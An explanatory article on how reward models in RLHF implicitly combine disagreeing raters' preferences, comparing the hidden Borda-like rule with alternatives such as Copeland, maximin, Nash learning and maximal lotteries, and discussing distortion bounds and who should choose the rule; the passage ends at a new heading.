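# Should reward models aggregate, personalize or stay neutral on contested preferences?

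## How does a reward model settle disagreements without saying so?

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that scores the responses a language model might produce. To build one, developers have people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they like better. Developers then fit the reward model so that its scores match those choices as closely as possible, and train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants.

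The people who compare responses, called raters, annotators or labelers, do not always agree. They differ in politics, religion, wealth and how much caution they will tolerate from a chatbot. But each response gets only one score, so training has to combine their conflicting preferences by some rule, much like a rule for counting ballots. In standard RLHF nobody writes this rule down, because it is a side effect of the statistics used to fit a single reward model. Combining conflicting judgments in this unstated way is hidden aggregation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that examines the rule using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

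### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually start from a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. They have it write several responses to each of many prompts. In OpenAI's InstructGPT work of 2022, raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Each pair becomes a record containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

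To get from such records to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, then

P(a rater prefers a to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means even odds, and *a* wins about 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and about 95% with a gap of 3. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to a 1928 paper on chess by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and statisticians have since applied it to wine tasting, journal citations and animal behavior.

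Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all records. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a score on its own does not measure how good a response is.

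The second stage trains the language model against these scores. For this purpose it helps to think of the language model as a policy, a rule π that gives each possible response y a probability. Developers look for the policy that maximizes

average of r(y) under π − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here π_base is the model before this stage, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. For a single prompt the problem has an exact solution. Let q be the distribution with q(y) proportional to π_base(y)·exp(βr(y)). A line of algebra turns the objective into −(1/β)·KL(π ‖ q) plus a constant. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is q itself:

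π(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(βr(y)).

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and β sets how strongly the score affects that factor. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows why small distortions in the scores matter. Halpern and colleagues point out that when β is large, even a small difference between two responses' scores shifts a lot of probability from one to the other.

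### What the reward model never sees

The record of a comparison leaves out almost everything about the person who made it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is the obvious example, since developers pool comparisons anonymously. Hidden context can also include a rater's carelessness or inconsistency, information the rater has but the model's input lacks, such as the date, and differences in the instructions raters followed when developers merge their comparisons.

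That last kind is easy to study because the experimenter knows what is missing. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful and honest response in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless response in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted one reward model to each half and one to both together, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted to the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of these prompts. The model fitted to the harmlessness half did so on only 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at picking the helpful response to an ordinary question. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

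Safety loses to helpfulness on a quarter of such prompts because of how the reward model fit the data, without anyone deciding that it should. The figure describes the model's scores, not how a finished chatbot behaves, and the two halves of the data conflict because of their instructions rather than anyone's convictions. But the fitting works the same way when the raters themselves disagree.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

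Under idealized conditions, a fitted reward model ranks responses exactly by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the other options on average. This holds for one prompt with a fixed set of responses when raters compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give each response any score.

The proof is short. Write p(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z. At the best-fitting scores, a small change in any one score cannot improve the fit, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each r(y) must be zero. Working out that derivative gives, for every response y,

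sum over z ≠ y of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z ≠ y of p(y, z).

The right side is the Borda count of y, up to a constant factor, and the left side is the fitted scores' prediction of that same total. Adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides extends the left-hand sum to all responses, including y. The left side is then f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over every response z. Because f is the same function for all responses and strictly increasing, one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

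Nowhere does the argument require that raters really behave as the Bradley–Terry formula says. If they do not, the fit goes through anyway, and Borda's rule is what it delivers. (If raters compare some responses more often than others, the average gives those responses more weight.)

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the theorem for RLHF with hidden context, but its core is almost a century old. Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo had already shown that when all players in a chess tournament meet equally often, their fitted strengths rank them in the same order as their total scores. Lester Ford derived this again in 1957, apparently without knowing Zermelo's paper. The result is reassuring for a tournament, since organizers already rank players by total score, but much less reassuring for a population that disagrees about values.

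Rewriting the Borda count as an average of percentiles shows why. Each rater contributes the response's percentile in their own ranking, regardless of how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked this on artificial data, with options spread evenly from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own position to everyone, while an option from 0.8 upward was worth twice its position to half the raters and nothing to the other half. The fitted scores followed the Borda count rather than the average utility, and the difference is large. The option at the very top has the highest average utility, 1, but its Borda count is 0.55, the same as that of an option worth 0.45 to everyone.

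So the rule favors broad acceptance over strong support. This can be useful, because a compromise that no group much minds can be better than a response that some raters love and others hate. But it can also make answers bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that models may feel like "the safe average" partly for this reason, not only because developers trained them to be careful.

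The theorem has a limit, because an actual reward model produces all its scores from the same parameters and so cannot score each response freely. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model linear in fixed features cannot carry out Borda's rule. They also construct cases in which every rater prefers one response to another, but the fitted linear model ranks the second one higher. Standard reward learning therefore tends toward Borda's rule but can fall short of it in practice.

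### A student grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that builds an assistant for high school students applying to college and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most of the customers come from well-off families and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so they mark other content as better. The trained assistant then mentions the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but a serious loss for the students who need the money.

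Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of raters mildly prefer the other content, which is worth 1 to them, while grant information is worth 0. The remaining 20% badly need the grant information, which is worth 10 to them, while the other content is worth 0. Every rater picks whichever is worth more to them.

When there are only two responses, *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) gives the best-fitting reward gap as ln(η/(1 − η)), where η is the share of raters on the winning side. For η = 0.8, the other content's reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. But the grant information has higher average utility, at 0.2 × 10 = 2 per rater compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the other content.

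If π_base gives the two responses equal probability, the trained policy's odds between them are exp(β × ln 4), or 4 to the power β.

| β | Odds for the majority's choice | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | about 99.9% |

At β = 1, the assistant talks about the grant one time in five, matching the share of raters who wanted it to. At β = 5, it almost never does, even though the raters' preferences and the scores are the same.

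Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would change nothing in the table, because a comparison records which response a rater preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons, however many, can always recover the ranking by average utility. But average utility is not obviously the right target. They note that a rule that gives full weight to intensity caters to whoever holds the most extreme preferences, which could also be dangerous.

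### When developers take a majority vote first

Before fitting a reward model, some developers collect several judgments on the same pair of responses, keep the majority's verdict and discard the rest as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems have worked this way. This practice changes the voting rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that a reward model fitted to such labels ranks responses by Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests each response wins and ignores the margins.

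In a second example, the two rules give different results. There are three responses: essay advice alone (A), essay advice with a paragraph on the grant (B), and grant information alone (C). Suppose 60% of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Average share who prefer it to another (Borda) | Majority contests won (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|
| A: essay advice | 60% | 2 |
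| B: advice and grant | 70% | 1 |
| C: grant only | 20% | 0 |

A reward model fitted to the raw judgments ranks the compromise first, while one fitted to majority labels ranks the majority's favorite first. The Borda result also depends on C, which most raters like least. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 under either rule.

Majority labels also affect the gap between the two scores, which the ranking alone does not show. In the two-response case above, they turn the 80–20 split into 100–0, as if the 20% who need the grant had never taken part. An and colleagues note that no finite gap is best when labels are unanimous, because a wider gap always fits slightly better. The gap therefore grows until something else in training limits it, such as a penalty on large scores or early stopping.

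Xiao and colleagues add that ordinary RLHF often behaves like Copeland's rule without anyone planning it, because most pairs get only one rater, as a second would double the cost. This is true of the labels in the dataset, but not necessarily of the population's preferences. With one randomly chosen rater per pair, a response's expected number of wins is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it in each contest. This is 1.2 for A and 1.4 for B, which is the same order that Borda gives. To the extent that a reward model pools many similar prompts, it should move back toward Borda. Which of the two rules a company ends up with may therefore depend on its labeling budget.

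### Error, fact and value

Some disagreements among raters don't deserve protection. Three raters might reject the response about the grant for different reasons and still leave the same record in the dataset. One clicks the wrong button, another wrongly believes that the grant is a loan students must pay back, and the third understands what the grant is but thinks that families should not rely on public money.

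The statistics fit best when disagreement comes from rater error. If people share one underlying view and slip at random, pooling their conflicting labels cancels the errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank responses by average utility when deviations from that average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each. The student grant example breaks that condition because opinions vary far more about the grant information than about the alternative.

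The answer to a factual dispute does not depend on what raters believe, so counting their votes is a poor way to find it. If 80% of raters believe that the grant is a loan, looking it up is still the way to settle the question.

A contested matter is a question on which informed people disagree at least partly because their values differ. On such a question, there is no true score for the average of the labels to approach. Standard RLHF still treats the disagreement as noise, and Halpern and colleagues describe it as treating raters as interchangeable. Many real questions involve both facts and values. Whether the state should pay for college depends partly on how grants affect graduation rates, which research can inform, and partly on what citizens owe one another, which research cannot settle. A rough test is whether raters would still disagree if they all took more care and had the same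 evidence. An 80–20 split in a dataset doesn't show this, so somebody has to ask the raters why they chose as they did.

Developers who accept that they are aggregating values can respond in three ways. They can choose the combining rule deliberately and defend it publicly. They can personalize, learning a separate reward for each user instead of a single score. Or they can train the model to stay neutral on contested matters, by abstaining or presenting several views.

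Legitimacy, polarization and manipulation all bear on that choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that when the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the policy optimizes an implicit rule rather than society's preferences. A model fitted to each user could polarize people by feeding them their own opinions. Raters may manipulate the scores by misreporting their preferences, and a model that can predict what pleases a particular person may also influence what that person comes to want.

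## Which voting or welfare rule could replace the hidden one?

A developer who wants a different rule has to choose one, because changing the training method does not by itself change the rule. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the resulting policy also follows the Borda count.

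Welfare rules use utilities, which are numbers for how much each response is worth to each person, while voting rules use only each person's preferences between responses. Economists use the term "social welfare function" for a rule that turns either kind of information into one ranking for the group. In the table, u_i(y) is the utility of response y to rater i, and n is the number of raters.

| Rule | What the winning response maximizes | What the rule values |
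|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | (1/n) · sum of u_i(y) | Total benefit, however unevenly it falls |
| Nash product | (product of u_i(y))^(1/n) | Benefit that leaves nobody close to zero |
| Maximin | smallest u_i(y) | The position of the worst-off rater |
| Majority (Copeland) | number of head-to-head majorities | Having more than half on one's side |
| Borda count | average share who prefer y to another response | Broad acceptance |

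*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends the utilitarian sum by arguing that it follows from widely accepted axioms, but the theorem it relies on concerns preferences over gambles, while the paper's utilities concern outcomes without risk. The usual objection is that the sum ignores inequality. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The sum ranks them equally, while the Nash product ranks the first higher, with a geometric mean of 2 against √3 (about 1.73).

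These two rules also place different requirements on raters' utilities. Doubling one rater's utilities gives that rater more influence over the sum but not over the Nash product, because every response's product grows by the same factor. Adding a constant to one rater's utilities can change which response has the highest Nash product, though not which has the highest sum, so the Nash product needs an agreed zero point.

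Chakraborty and colleagues brought maximin into language model training in 2024 with a method called MaxMin-RLHF. It sorts raters into groups with similar choices, fits a reward model r_g to each group g, and looks for the policy that maximizes

min over g of (average of r_g(y) under π) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

One difficulty is that comparisons fix only the gaps between a group's scores, so a group whose scores all happened to sit far above the others' would never count as the worst off. Someone has to choose a zero point for each group before the minimum across groups is meaningful.

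### A majority of 51%

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether the state should pay for college. Response A argues that students should pay, B argues that the state should, and C sets out both cases. Of the raters, 51% rank them A, C, B, and 49% rank them C, B, A.

Majority rule picks A, which beats both B and C by 51 to 49. Borda picks C because it has the highest average win rate. C wins 49% of the time against A and always against B, for an average of 74.5%, while A averages 51% and B 24.5%.

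The rankings do not settle what the welfare rules would pick, so assume some utilities.

| Response | Worth to the 51% | Worth to the 49% | Average | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: students pay | 10 | 1 | 5.59 | 3.24 | 1 |
| B: state pays | 1 | 2 | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1 |
| C: both cases | 4 | 5 | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4 |

The utilitarian sum now agrees with majority rule on A, and the Nash product and maximin agree with Borda on C. But these agreements depend on the particular values in the table. If C were worth 9 to the majority instead of 4, its average would rise to 7.04 and the sum would pick C as well. If instead the minority valued B at 4 and A at 3, with the rest of the original table unchanged, the Nash product would switch to A, at 5.54 against 4.46 for C, and maximin would stay with C. Neither change alters anyone's ranking, so neither would show in the comparisons.

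MaxMin-RLHF selects a policy rather than a single response, so it can do slightly better than always giving C. A policy that gives A one time in ten and C otherwise is worth 4.6 to each group.

Whether A or C should win depends on what the vote is for. A defender of majority rule can point out that more than half the raters put A first, and that A would also win under Borda if B, which nobody put first, were removed. A defender of Borda can reply that a policy built on A gives 49% of its users their least favorite answer because of a two-point lead.

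### When majorities form a cycle

Majority rule also has a problem, because majorities can contradict one another. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8).

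Three respectable voting rules give three different winners here. Borda picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks B.

A maximal lottery avoids breaking the cycle by choosing probabilities instead of a winner. Let M(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

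sum over y and z of p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z) ≥ 0.

If one response comes from p and another from q, the raters will not, on balance, prefer the one from q. For the 23 voters, the solution gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. B gets the highest probability because its only defeat is by a single vote, and the Borda winner C gets the lowest. When one response beats every other, the lottery gives it a probability of 1. The college question would therefore always get answer A, and the lottery would not protect the 49%.

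The inequality also describes a game in which two players each submit a lottery and the one with the more popular response wins. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, plays this game with language models. Developers fit a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one raters will prefer, so no response ever gets a score of its own. They then look for

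π* = the policy that maximizes, over π, the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that raters prefer a response from π to one from π′. In practice both policies pay a KL penalty for moving away from π_base, and training approximates the solution by self-play, in which the policy competes against responses from its own versions. For a single prompt with a fixed set of responses and no penalty, the result is a maximal lottery.

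*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that Nash learning gives the same policy as RLHF if the payoff from a comparison splits into one term for each response. Nash learning can make a difference only where a single score per response fails to capture how raters choose.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem as proof that nobody can combine conflicting preferences fairly. Arrow set four conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings. The group ranking must be complete and free of cycles. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. And the group's ranking of A against B may depend only on how individuals rank A against B, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow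 proved that only dictatorships, in which the group's strict preferences always follow one person's, meet all four conditions.

Every voting rule above violates some condition. Borda violates independence because, in the college example, the presence of B decides between A and C. Ranking responses by pairwise majorities can produce cycles. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the later literature generally shows that independence must be weakened, which still leaves many workable rules. For a reward model, this means that the choice of responses shown to raters will influence the outcome, so developers should treat that choice as part of the rule.

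The theorem takes rankings as input, so it does not apply to the utilitarian sum, which compares A with B using only the utilities of those two options and never produces a cycle. But the sum requires utilities that are comparable between people, which ordinary preference comparisons do not provide. The theorem in its original form does not cover maximal lotteries either, because they return probabilities, but the probabilities they give to A and B can still depend on C.

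### The trouble with near-copies

Suppose 55% of raters prefer response A to response B. With only these two responses, A wins under both Borda and majority rule. Now add B′, a paraphrase of B with one clumsy sentence, which everybody likes a little less than B. The 55% rank the responses A, B, B′, and the 45% rank them B, B′, A. A still wins 55% of its comparisons, but B wins 45% of its comparisons against A and 100% against B′, for an average of 72.5%. Adding a worse version of B has changed the Borda winner from A to B. A still wins under majority rule because it beats both versions of B by 55 to 45.

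This is the college example with different labels and percentages. In both, a minority's favorite overtakes A because all raters prefer it to a third response. That looks like a reasonable compromise if the third response is a separate point of view, but like an accident if it is a paraphrase. A rule that uses only the comparisons can't treat these cases differently, because the pattern of rankings is the same. To do so, it would also need information about which responses are similar.

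Language models make the problem common. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's answers to a prompt tend to be many wordings of a few basic answers, so the number of versions of each answer is weak evidence of what people want.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes any score. They proved that standard reward learning is not robust in this sense. It counts each near-copy as a full opponent, which pulls every response's average toward its result against that one answer. Their fix represents responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and gives each response y a weight w(y) equal to the fraction of the space that lies nearer to y than to any other response. The training loss then multiplies the term for each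 pair of responses y and z by w(y) · w(z). A newly added near-copy takes most of its weight from the original.

Procaccia and colleagues tested this on the prompt "Describe Paris." A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Reward models trained in the standard way on the original data gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies, descriptions of art scored highest. With the weighted loss, adding near-copies hardly changed the average scores for the three topics. The researchers built the example to show the effect and make no claim about how often near-copies distort real training data.

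The guarantee assumes that raters barely distinguish between near-copies, which isn't true of the paraphrase B′. If A has a weight of 1/2 and B and B′ have 1/4 each, the weighted fit still puts B ahead of A whenever more than 70% of raters prefer B to B′. Without weights, the threshold is 65%. The repair works against copies that are practically interchangeable, but it helps much less if most raters can tell that one version is worse. It also depends on which similarity measure developers choose. Maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact duplicates, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate ones can shift the probabilities.

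### Overriding a unanimous preference

All the rules so far would respect a unanimous preference between two responses, provided that each response can have any score. (Maximin might declare a tie.) A linear reward model can override one, and the proof in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* needs only six responses and two features. Call the features length and warmth, so that

score = w₁ · length + w₂ · warmth.

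In a simple example, three responses differ in length and warmth, both measured relative to response *c*, which scores 0 on each. Response *a* has length 2 and warmth 1, and *b* has length 1 and warmth 1. If 60% of the raters rank them *a*, *b*, *c* and the other 40% rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight w₁ of about 0.27 and warmth a weight w₂ of 0, because length alone accounts for the pattern.

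We can now add a near-copy of each response. All three copies are slightly shorter than the originals, and the copy of *c* is also slightly warmer. Everyone prefers this copy to *c*. The majority likes length and warmth but cares much more about warmth, and the minority dislikes length and is indifferent to warmth. But the fitted model gives length a positive weight and warmth almost none, so it scores the copy below *c*. The many comparisons between long and short responses determine the weights, and the one comparison on which everyone agrees is too small to change them.

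The theorem covers a broad family of training losses, including the one behind the Bradley–Terry model. Taking majority votes first doesn't solve the problem, because any rule for such a linear model that uses only which response won each majority vote must sometimes override a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* offers a rule that never does. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some choice of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. This can be computed efficiently by solving a series of small linear programs.

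The proof does not cover real reward models, which learn their features along with the weights. However, Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that the failure also occurs in richer models. In practice, raters will rarely be unanimous, but a preference that nearly everyone shares can also get lost if few of the comparisons test the relevant feature.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

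Some loss of average utility is unavoidable when the data contain only comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could reach to the average utility of the policy the rule selects. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means users may get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

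Gölz and colleagues put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that rater i prefers y to z with probability σ(η · (u_i(y) − u_i(z))). The parameter η sets how reliably choices follow utilities. If η is 5, for example, a rater picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. The results depend on one quantity,

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. No rule that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a distortion below D(η). Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. Bradley–Terry reward learning without a KL penalty picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most D(η)², which grows like η²/4, and at least about η when η is large.

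| η | Best possible guarantee, reached by Nash learning | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Reliable raters make things worse because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Raters waver when a preference is mild but not when it is strong. As η grows, even mild preferences produce steady choices, and this difference disappears.

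The lower bound comes from a population in which this hides the best response. A small share q of raters gets utility 1 from a special response and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and a tiny amount ε from each of the others. Now choose q so that the special response wins exactly half of its comparisons, which requires

q · (σ(η) − ½) = (1 − q) · ηε/4.

The special response has average utility q, and every other response has average utility (1 − q)ε. The ratio of the two is D(η). But every comparison in the data splits 50–50, so we can't tell from the data which response is special.

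Nash learning reaches the bound by a short argument. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the shape of the logistic curve guarantees that

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · (u − v/D(η)).

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any policy it could face, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over raters and responses gives 0 ≤ W(Nash) − W(best)/D(η), where W is average utility, so the Nash policy achieves at least 1/D(η) of the maximum. The corresponding proof for Borda requires using the inequality twice, which produces the square in its bound.

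Real training also keeps the policy close to π_base. Nash learning retains its guarantee under this constraint, but Gölz and colleagues found cases where the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with η. In their construction, most comparisons involve a response that the base model almost never gives. Fitting those comparisons well makes the reward model misorder the two responses available to the policy.

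A later result makes the exponential loss look less alarming. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces it to the mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the base model tends to produce. If the two distributions match, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards has a distortion on the order of η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. If they differ, the loss in a typical case is roughly proportional to η times the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer whose main concern is average utility can therefore get much of the benefit of Nash learning without adopting it, by having raters compare fresh responses from the model in training. The case for Nash learning is stronger when developers reuse old comparisons of another model's responses.

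A rule can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash guarantee to many overlapping groups at once by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure welfare. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The experiment involved no language model, and coffee preferences are rarely matters of conviction. The gain also comes from serving groups differently, which is a step toward personalization.

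### What one comparison per rater cannot reveal

Rules that are sensitive to inequality need more than averages. Suppose two populations compare a warm response with a matter-of-fact one. In the first, nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random. In the second, half the raters love warmth and half can't stand it. With one comparison per rater, both datasets show a 50–50 split. But the warm response is harmless in the first population and makes half of the second miserable, a difference that matters a great deal under maximin and the Nash product.

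Asking raters a second, similar question distinguishes those who are indifferent from those with firm views. Indifferent raters repeat their earlier choice only half the time, while raters with firm views nearly always do. This works only if the dataset records that both answers came from the same person.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general theorem. It describes each response by a list of features φ(y) and each rater by a list of weights θ, with utility θ · φ(y). One comparison per rater identifies the average θ, and therefore the response with the highest average utility, but not how much utilities vary between raters. Two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of θ, and therefore the best response under any welfare function of the utilities. Asking each rater one graded question, whether they *strongly*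 prefer one response, also identifies the whole distribution, for almost any threshold of "strongly."

The theorem requires utilities to be linear in features the developer knows, and the developer must be able to construct a comparison that tests any combination of those features. All raters' weight lists must also have the same geometric length, so that no rater cares more overall than another.

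That last condition explains an apparent contradiction. Procaccia and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average reward, even with just two raters, two responses and unlimited comparisons. Ge and colleagues can recover average utility from one comparison per rater because they fix the overall intensity of everyone's preferences in advance. In the grant example, the students who badly need the information could not count for more than the others just because they have more at stake. This may be a fair principle, close to one person, one vote, but it is an assumption about how much each person's interests count, and it doesn't come from the comparisons.

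Other kinds of feedback can also help. Halpern and colleagues list choices among three responses and the time raters take to decide, which carries some information about how strongly they feel. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) suggests that some apparent disagreement may come from forcing people to choose when they have no clear preference. Letting raters declare a tie would reveal these cases.

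These changes cost little compared with collecting the comparisons. But a company that has pooled its comparisons anonymously can't confidently apply a maximin or Nash product rule to its old data, even if many raters answered dozens of questions.

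## Who may choose the rule, and can raters game it?

Even if every rater gives two linked answers, a company still has to decide whose preferences to collect, and someone has to choose the rule. The example of 23 voters with cyclic majorities showed that the rule alone can determine the outcome, so a developer who sees the votes before choosing a rule can also choose the answer.

### Whose preferences count

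Conitzer and colleagues argue that the electorate should ideally be everyone the system affects. Since nobody can question all of them, a smaller group has to stand in. Developers could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. They could also use liquid democracy, in which people delegate their vote to someone they trust, who may delegate it again. Others would have to speak for small children, who can't easily state their preferences. In practice, the electorate has mostly been whoever took rating jobs through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI.

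Conitzer and colleagues expect a deliberate process to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to do better on questions of fact, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. However, voting does not correct a mistake that most raters share.

Letting raters vote on the rule doesn't solve the problem of who picks it. In the college example, 51% of raters get their favorite answer under majority rule, and the other 49% do better under Borda. If the raters choose between the two rules by majority vote, the 51% will get majority rule adopted.

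Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle* that the right principles for AI systems are those that a fair process would produce. They reject two popular targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless." They argue that both leave too many cases open and that neither justifies a system's behavior to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about what is valuable.

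That depends heavily on what "fair" means. One well-known answer is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023) discusses a proposal by Gabriel to choose principles for AI this way. People can debate a principle more easily than a dataset of thousands of individual choices.

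Behind the veil, raters wouldn't know whether they belonged to the 51% or the 49%, so they couldn't choose a rule to favor their own side. They could still disagree about how much risk to accept. With the utilities assumed earlier, answer A (students should pay) has the higher average and answer C (both cases) has the higher minimum, so someone willing to gamble would want a rule that picks A, and a cautious person would want one that picks C. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend average utility, while Rawls used his to defend giving priority to the worst off. The veil helps by removing self-interest from the choice of rule, but somebody still has to choose.

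### Are preferences the right input?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to adding up preferences at all and denies that they adequately represent what people value. It argues that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people concerned should negotiate those standards. We judge librarians in roughly this way, since a good librarian helps a reader find a book whether or not most people in town approve of it.

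*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a bare preference leaves out. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response politely asks for a rephrasing in English. The rater prefers the other, which is longer, names the two unknown words and asks for context. The rater's written explanation is about tone rather than detail: the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive. A reward model trained only on the choice could easily learn to reward length.

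Ratings also reveal little about dangers that rarely come up. If a model already refuses to produce abuse, raters rarely see any to reject, so the data won't show that they care. Bell and colleagues therefore combined raters' reasons for particular choices with general statements of what people want from AI. A language model rewrote both as candidate principles, and software grouped similar ones and selected the most representative. The grouping method used for the general statements was meant to keep smaller value groups represented. Survey participants strongly preferred the resulting list to one that a language model had inferred from the choices alone. Models trained on the two lists performed about equally well on standard benchmarks, but the one trained on the preferred list put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

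So the objection is a good argument against using comparisons as the only input. It is a weaker argument against aggregation itself, because people who negotiate standards will also disagree and need some way to reach a decision. Halpern and colleagues note that a written list of principles is also a product of aggregation, and that someone must use discretion when two principles conflict.

Agreement on principles can also be easy to reach. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents represented simulated people and drafted policies for governing swarms of AI agents. The agents agreed at the earliest possible round, and the simulated people were readily satisfied. Lasting disagreement appeared only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Language models may be more agreeable than the people they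 imitate, but the difference between the two tasks makes sense because a general statement can please everyone by leaving the trade-offs for later.

### Asking the public

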